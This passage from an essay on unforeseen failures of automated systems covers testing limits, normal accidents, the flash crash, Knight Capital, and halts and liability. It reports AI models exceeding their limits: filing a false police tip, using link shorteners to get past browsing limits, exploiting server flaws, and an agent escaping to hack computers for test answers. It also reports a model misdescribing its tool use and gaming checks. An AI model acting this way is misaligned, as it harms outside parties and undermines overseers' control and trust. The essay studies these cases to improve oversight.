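With 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.1% for testers who notice every failure and 1% for those who notice a tenth of them. For a failure they would never notice, *d* is zero and the tests set no limit. The NetHack agent's false successes went unnoticed until somebody watched it play, because the checking program counted them as real.

Testers can notice more if they read a system's output without a fixed list of faults to look for. In OpenAI's study, an automated audit of the simulated replies would have caught a new kind of misbehaviour, in which GPT-5.1 used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers already knew of this misbehaviour when they ran this part of the study, so the result is weaker evidence than a discovery before release would have been.

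### Which surprises tests can bound

Tests work best for improbable outcomes, because the designers know what to look for. If an outcome does not appear, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its likely rate. When nobody has worked out a consequence of the design, a test may provide more than an estimate. If a program always treats the same input in the same way, one run shows what it does with that input, though not with others.

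The Good–Turing estimate can indicate how often something that designers had not thought of will turn up, as long as conditions stay the same and testers notice it. It can therefore help designers estimate the probability of a catch-all such as "something else happens", which they would otherwise have to guess. But it does not identify the new possibility, so the railway company would not learn from it that it should check how staff label repairs.

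It also sets no limit on the harm a new kind of failure could do. Suppose the six failures that the company saw once each were all minor. If new kinds of failure turn up in no particular order of severity, the next has a one in seven chance of being worse than all six. It could be slightly worse, such as a crew arriving an hour late, or much worse, such as a faulty signal that nobody repairs before two trains collide.

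## Overseeing automated systems that may surprise their makers

A checklist covers only hazards somebody has already thought of. An inspector who visits the railway's depots with one might look for late repairs, duplicate entries and crews without the right tools. If the program passes on every item, the inspector will approve it, even at a depot where staff have spent months labelling routine jobs as urgent. Completing the checklist may also make people too confident, just as students who saw a shortened fault tree thought the car less likely to fail.

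Some precautions don't depend on knowing what will go wrong. For example, the railway can limit how many repairs the program may postpone. It can also let every depot manager switch the program off, though this only helps if a manager does so in time.

### Understanding that comes too late

Wiener argued in 1960 that people could lose control of a machine no cleverer than they were because people are slow. A driver may hit a wall before reacting to the sight of it. Likewise, people can criticise what a machine does, but their criticism may take effect only long after it matters.

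Wiener added that people who have the power to intervene also need information to know when to use it. He compared people without that information to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may work perfectly but who cannot stand because they cannot sense where their limbs are. The owner of his imaginary bottle factory could have stopped production at any time, but learned six months too late that he should have.

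This argument is strongest where people have to understand a problem before they can act on it, but they don't always have to. A driver can brake for a shape in the fog without knowing what it is. An automatic brake can act faster than the driver, but someone has to install it beforehand.

### Normal accidents

In the 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow gave a different reason for expecting checklists to fail. He argued that in some systems small faults will combine in ways nobody has listed. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the control system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Another instrument's reading led them to think the cooling system held too much water, so they cut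 back the emergency supply, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

By "normal" Perrow meant that such accidents follow from how a system is built, not that they are common. In a system with *complex interactions*, components affect one another in ways that operators do not expect or cannot see. In a system with *tight coupling*, each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow expected normal accidents where both conditions hold:

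| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | post offices | dams |
| **Complex interactions** | universities | nuclear plants |

Systems with complex interactions need people on the spot who can work out what is happening and improvise, while tightly coupled systems need drilled responses that everyone carries out at once. Perrow thought no organisation could do both well. Extra safety devices might not help, since each one adds more interactions. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power.

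Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley replied by studying organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. They found that these organisations manage to combine discipline with improvisation. A carrier's crew normally follows orders by rank, but even the most junior sailor on deck must suspend flight operations if they see a danger. Crews also train constantly, duplicate important checks and treat people well when they report their own mistakes.

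The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in 1993, using near misses with American nuclear weapons, and sided mostly with Perrow. In 1968 a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near the early-warning radar station at Thule in Greenland. The crew was watching the station so that, if it went silent, they could report whether an attack had destroyed it. If the bomber had hit the station, the crash could have set off the kind of false alarm that the flight was meant to prevent.

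The Berkeley researchers picked organisations with good records, so their cases cannot show how often the same practices fail elsewhere. Aircraft carriers are also a poor guide to new technology, since navies have had about a century to learn how landings go wrong. Perrow's categories are loose enough that someone could wait until a system fails before deciding it was complex and tightly coupled. Still, both sides could accept loosening the coupling to give people more time.

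### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

Financial exchanges have tried to oversee automated trading. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, in what is now called the flash crash. The trouble started in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A fund manager was using an algorithm to sell E-Minis worth $4.1 billion, according to the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010). WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the algorithm was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

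The rule was presumably meant to keep the sale from overwhelming the market, since 9% of a quiet minute's trading is not much. But high volume does not always mean that many people want to buy. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts, then sold them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

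A simple model shows how such a loop can run away. Let *V<sub>t</sub>* be the number of contracts traded in minute *t*, *B* the trading that has nothing to do with the sale, and *m* the number of trades that result from each contract the algorithm sells, counting its own:

$$V_t = B + 0.09\,m\,V_{t-1}$$

If *m* is 5, volume settles at about 1.8 times *B*. If *m* is above 1/0.09, or about 11, volume never settles, and the algorithm sells more every minute. The loop looks like an uncomputed consequence because anyone could have written down this equation beforehand, but the algorithm's designers could not have known *m*, which depended on other firms' programs.

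FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. in New York. Investors reducing their holdings, including the one using the algorithm, sold a net total of about 80,000 contracts, while those increasing theirs bought only about 50,000. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for CME, the company that runs the exchange, said the price then dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on the sale of 1,100 contracts. At $50 a point, that is a loss of $637.50 per contract.

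At 2:45:28 the exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds. According to the Institute for Financial Markets, traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not carry out any orders. Buyers returned, prices steadied and the E-Mini began to recover. The fund manager's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, while prices rose.

The five-second pause therefore seems to have worked without removing the cause or even identifying it. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records that regulators released their final report on 30 September, 147 days after the crash. Their explanation was still incomplete. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

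CME Group (2010) credits its pause with the recovery. The company has an interest in saying so, and nobody can test what would have happened without the pause, but the E-Mini did reach its low for the day at exactly that moment. The pause did not protect individual shares, where a second crisis began at about the same time and some shares traded at a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well that day but could be too short if major news broke.

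### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Two years later, the brokerage Knight Capital had no automatic pause where it needed one. The failure began with old code in the program that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

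This code, called Power Peg, split a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares traded so that it could stop once the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg afterward. In July 2012 they wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's on-off setting to activate the new code. A technician then copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers.

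When the market opened on 1 August, the setting activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. With no counter to stop it, Power Peg kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. By then Knight had bought $3.5 billion of some shares and sold $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It eventually lost over $460 million.

The technician made an ordinary mistake, but all the code ran as written. Someone who knew the code's whole history could have worked out what would happen, so this too was an uncomputed consequence. Knight's compliance staff had recently reviewed the firm's safeguards, mostly by listing them and confirming that they worked. They did not ask what would happen if the order-sending program itself went wrong. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled".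 Nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened, but the technology team tried to find and fix the fault while the program was still trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made things worse by activating Power Peg on those servers as well.

Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If the total of $6.65 billion had built up at a steady rate, it would have passed $2 million in less than a second. A rough calculation shows what an automatic stop might have saved, assuming that the loss stayed in proportion to the position:

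| Trading stops after | Position | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $170,000 |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 10 minutes | $1.5 billion | $102 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

Losses from the shorter periods would probably have been even smaller, because small trades move prices less. Whoever set up the stop would have needed to know only that Knight should never hold that much stock by accident, without knowing about Power Peg, the missing counter or the eighth server.

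### How a halt limits the damage

Both cases fit a simple formula for harm that builds up over time:

$$\text{harm} \approx h \times (t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{stop}})$$

Here *h* is the harm done per minute, *t*<sub>notice</sub> the time until someone or something detects the problem, and *t*<sub>stop</sub> the time from then until the system stops. At Knight, *h* averaged about $10 million. Staff noticed the positions quickly, so most of the damage happened while they were trying to stop the program.

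A halt can reduce *t*<sub>stop</sub> almost to zero, and an automatic one can reduce *t*<sub>notice</sub> as well. But stopping has to be safer than carrying on, as it is for an exchange that pauses for five seconds but not for an aircraft's control system. The formula also doesn't help when the first failure does all the harm, as it would if one mislabelled repair caused a fatal crash.

### A false tip to the police

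At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description.

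Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. It admitted that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Much like Bird and Layzell's rule against mains hum, the instructions listed foreseen hazards, and they did not cover the tip. It is hard to say whether anyone at Anthropic had thought of a model filling in a sensitive form, because no one has published what the people who wrote the instructions expected.

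Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 or 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable", though they had not known about the tip either. They then found it in the website's records, already marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that nobody had forwarded it to them. A spam filter works without anyone knowing why a particular message is worthless, and this one had probably kept detectives from wasting time on the tip.

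The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic made public on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups. Models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data, used link-shortening services to get past limits in their own browsing tool, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact".

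The company describes most of this behaviour as "persistence", meaning the model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task. This does not seem to explain the tip, since nothing had blocked the model. Anthropic thinks Claude was probably just producing example content, without intending to mislead anyone.

Anthropic has changed its training and built tools that blocked all the described cases when it tested them. This is useful, but the tests covered only behaviour the company already knew about. As a broader measure, it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour. This prevents a model under evaluation from sending any form to anyone, including kinds nobody has thought of.

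### Limiting what a system can reach

Cutting off a system's internet access prevents any harm that would have to travel over the internet, however surprising the system's behavior. But developers will learn less about how a model behaves on real websites if they test it on copies, and a product that can't connect to anything is not much use to its customers.

Barriers also have to work in practice, and designers may not know every connection between a system and the outside world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. At OpenAI, an AI agent got out through a flaw that nobody had known about. The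 Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that it then spent five days breaking into other computers, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to its test.

### Releasing in stages

Developers can also limit how many people use a system at first. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. This gave those organisations time to repair weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools. But the public had to wait for the model, and Anthropic decided who got it first.

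If people notice a problem only after a certain number of cases, a staged release mainly reduces the harm done after they notice it. Suppose nobody at the railway sees a pattern until ten repairs have been delayed. Ten repairs will then be late whether the program runs at one depot or at fifty. But if managers need a month to investigate, the program will do about fifty times as much harm during that month at fifty depots as at one. A pattern may also be easier to see when all ten cases happen in the same place.

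Early users can differ from later ones, so a small release may not reveal how the public will use a system. Limiting who can buy access also doesn't control how the model itself behaves. In one of the cases Anthropic published in October, Mythos Preview, which had been kept off the market, could not reach a tool on a university's website, so it exploited a flaw to run commands on the university's server.

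### Monitoring and incident reports

Monitoring can catch surprises that testing missed, but only if the monitors recognise them. Anthropic first looked for unauthorised access in about 141,000 records of its models' work. This search found three of the four cases but missed a set of records that had also involved internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, and software flagged 9.2 million of these, about 2%, for Claude to review. The wider search found all four cases and no others as serious. The false tip, which Anthropic considers much less severe, came to light nearly three weeks after the company published this result.

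Searching that many records is expensive, and monitoring ordinary customers intrudes on their privacy. Searching old records also comes too late to prevent the harm they describe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster safeguard, a program that monitors for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Like the trading pause, it can stop a model before anyone knows why the model is acting this way.

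Incident reports help other developers because they can warn them of hazards that surprised one company. But companies that report their own failures risk lawsuits and bad publicity, and they may have to leave out details that would help attackers. Anthropic did not name most of the organisations affected, partly to avoid helping attackers and partly because the organisations asked it not to.

Readers of a report can also learn too narrow a lesson. In October 2011, ten months before Power Peg, Knight mistakenly used test data to quote prices in a live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. It responded by restricting that system and adding an item to a checklist. The SEC faulted Knight for not asking whether it could stop mistaken orders from *any* system. If Knight had asked this in 2011, it might have avoided the Power Peg loss.

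### Stopping, reversing and independent review

The power to stop a system is useful only if someone is willing to use it. A false alarm can be costly, and employees may fear losing their jobs if they halt a profitable program for no good reason. On aircraft carriers, crew members have a duty to suspend operations when they see a danger. Knight Capital had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty program from the market.

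Reversing what a system did can repair some of the harm done before it was stopped, but not a death or the disclosure of a secret. After the flash crash, exchanges could cancel trades because they had a record of each one. But cancelling a trade takes something away from the person on the other side, who may have acted in good faith. After Knight's failure, the exchanges cancelled trades in only a handful of stocks.

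Independent reviewers can question assumptions that everyone on a team shares, so they are most useful for finding possibilities the team has not thought of. Even preparing for their review can help. Anthropic discovered the gap in its first search while collecting records to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, welcomed the October disclosures but said they showed the need for independent verification.

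Reviewers need access to secret material and time to study it, which developers may be reluctant to give. Reviewers' tests can also cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which the AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

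### What the law requires

Legal duties often depend on what somebody could have foreseen. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose staff, to assess known and reasonably foreseeable risks. They must consider both the intended use and *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

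This standard can cover possibilities that the designers never thought of. If the Act's high-risk rules applied to the railway's program, a regulator could say that staff often relabel their work to get it done sooner, and that the designer should have foreseen this even if they did not.

The Act also has rules for what the assessment misses. Makers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale, make it possible for people to stop them, and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them and sooner for the most serious ones. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU moved during the year to postpone most of them until December 2027 or later. Separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess large-scale risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

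California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which it defines as *foreseeable* and material risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours.

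These time limits start when the developer learns of an incident, so none of them would have shortened the 72 days it took Anthropic to find the false tip. The tip was also far too minor to count as a critical safety incident under California law. A deadline that starts on discovery may reward a company for not looking hard, since the company has no deadline for incidents it hasn't found. The EU's duty to monitor partly addresses this problem.

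### Who should pay for what nobody foresaw?

A new EU directive on product liability makes manufacturers liable for injuries and certain other harm caused by defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. It explicitly treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control.

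Courts applying the same defence under the previous directive have asked what the most advanced accessible knowledge would have revealed, not what the manufacturer knew, so failing to anticipate a defect isn't enough. If a product built like the evolved radio had injured someone, the defence would probably fail, since physicists had understood for a century how a strip of metal can pick up radio waves. It might succeed for harm caused by something like emergent misalignment before researchers announced it in February 2025. A victim's lawyer could reply that anyone could have discovered the effect by fine-tuning a model and asking it a few questions. It isn't clear how a court would decide.

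One argument against the defence is that manufacturers can spread the cost. Suppose a company sells a million devices, and an undiscoverable defect does €50,000 of harm to each of 100 people. Compensating them all would cost €5 million, which the company could cover by adding €5 to the price of each device. Without compensation, each victim loses €50,000. The company also profits from the risk, while the victims may never have bought the product. Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence altogether under the previous directive, and the new one still allows countries to restrict it under certain conditions.

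A company that has to pay for any harm its product causes, even harm it had no way of discovering, has a reason to install limits, monitors and off switches, which work against unforeseen harm. Defenders of the exemption argue that liability cannot deter a company from something it could not have discovered, and they are right that it gives the company no reason to take a specific precaution it has never thought of. Insurers may also find such risks impossible to price, and companies might abandon useful products. Still, the incentive to install general safeguards seems a good reason to make companies pay, at least up to an amount they can insure.

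Knight bore most of the losses from its own surprise, but Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, argues that AI developers often will not, because the harm may be spread thinly across society. If a chatbot slightly distorts the political views of millions of people, for instance, no individual loses enough to sue. Liability is a weak incentive in such cases, so Kolt favors regulation.

### Preparing for the unspecified

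A *black swan*, a term popularised by the writer Nassim Taleb, is an event that is unexpected, extremely consequential and easy to explain afterwards. Kolt argues that AI could cause such events because its abilities can appear without warning, and that lawmakers should prepare for them as they do for pandemics and financial crises. Kolt groups the proposals for doing so under five headings: anticipation, diversification, scalability, experimentation and recalibrating risk. Anticipation can help with improbable outcomes and with consequences nobody worked out, but it helps least with possibilities nobody conceived of, which best fit Taleb's description. Diversification and experimentation seem more promising for those, since neither requires lawmakers to guess the right danger first.

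Kolt also criticised the EU's AI Act, then a proposal, for focusing on immediate risks. The final version partly addresses this with rules for the most powerful general-purpose models.

The law professor Hilary Allen finds that safety worries dominate the debate about driverless cars, which companies test extensively before handing over control, but feature much less in discussions of automated finance. Passengers can easily picture a car crash, so this may be another case of people neglecting risks that nobody has named for them.

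Critics of precaution reply that an unspecified danger can justify forbidding anything. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strong precautionary principle would forbid even doing nothing, because inaction has risks too. A regulator who blocks a medical AI system because it might do unforeseen harm could equally be blocking a cure that nobody expected. Strict enough rules would also have prevented many welcome surprises, such as AlphaGo's Move 37, which a rule limiting players to expert-approved moves would have excluded. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) takes a self-described contrarian stance against the constant calls to "future proof" the law against new technologies.

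The objection is convincing against bans justified only by the claim that "something might happen", but much weaker against measures that leave most uses open. A five-second pause does not prevent any trade, and an automatic limit on Knight's holdings would not have affected its normal business. Such measures have drawbacks too, but people can estimate them without knowing what the surprise will be. The case for stricter measures is strongest where a system could do great, irreversible harm.

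Regulators also have to decide when to act. David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. The AI Act's history illustrates the difficulty of regulating early. The European Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after such models became widely used.

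Collingridge's answer was to prefer technologies that people can still correct cheaply after discovering a mistake. For the railway, this could mean keeping its human schedulers for a few years after the program takes over, an expense that looks wasteful as long as nothing goes wrong. If the railway dismisses them in the first month, a depot manager can still switch the program off, but nobody there will know how to schedule the repairs.
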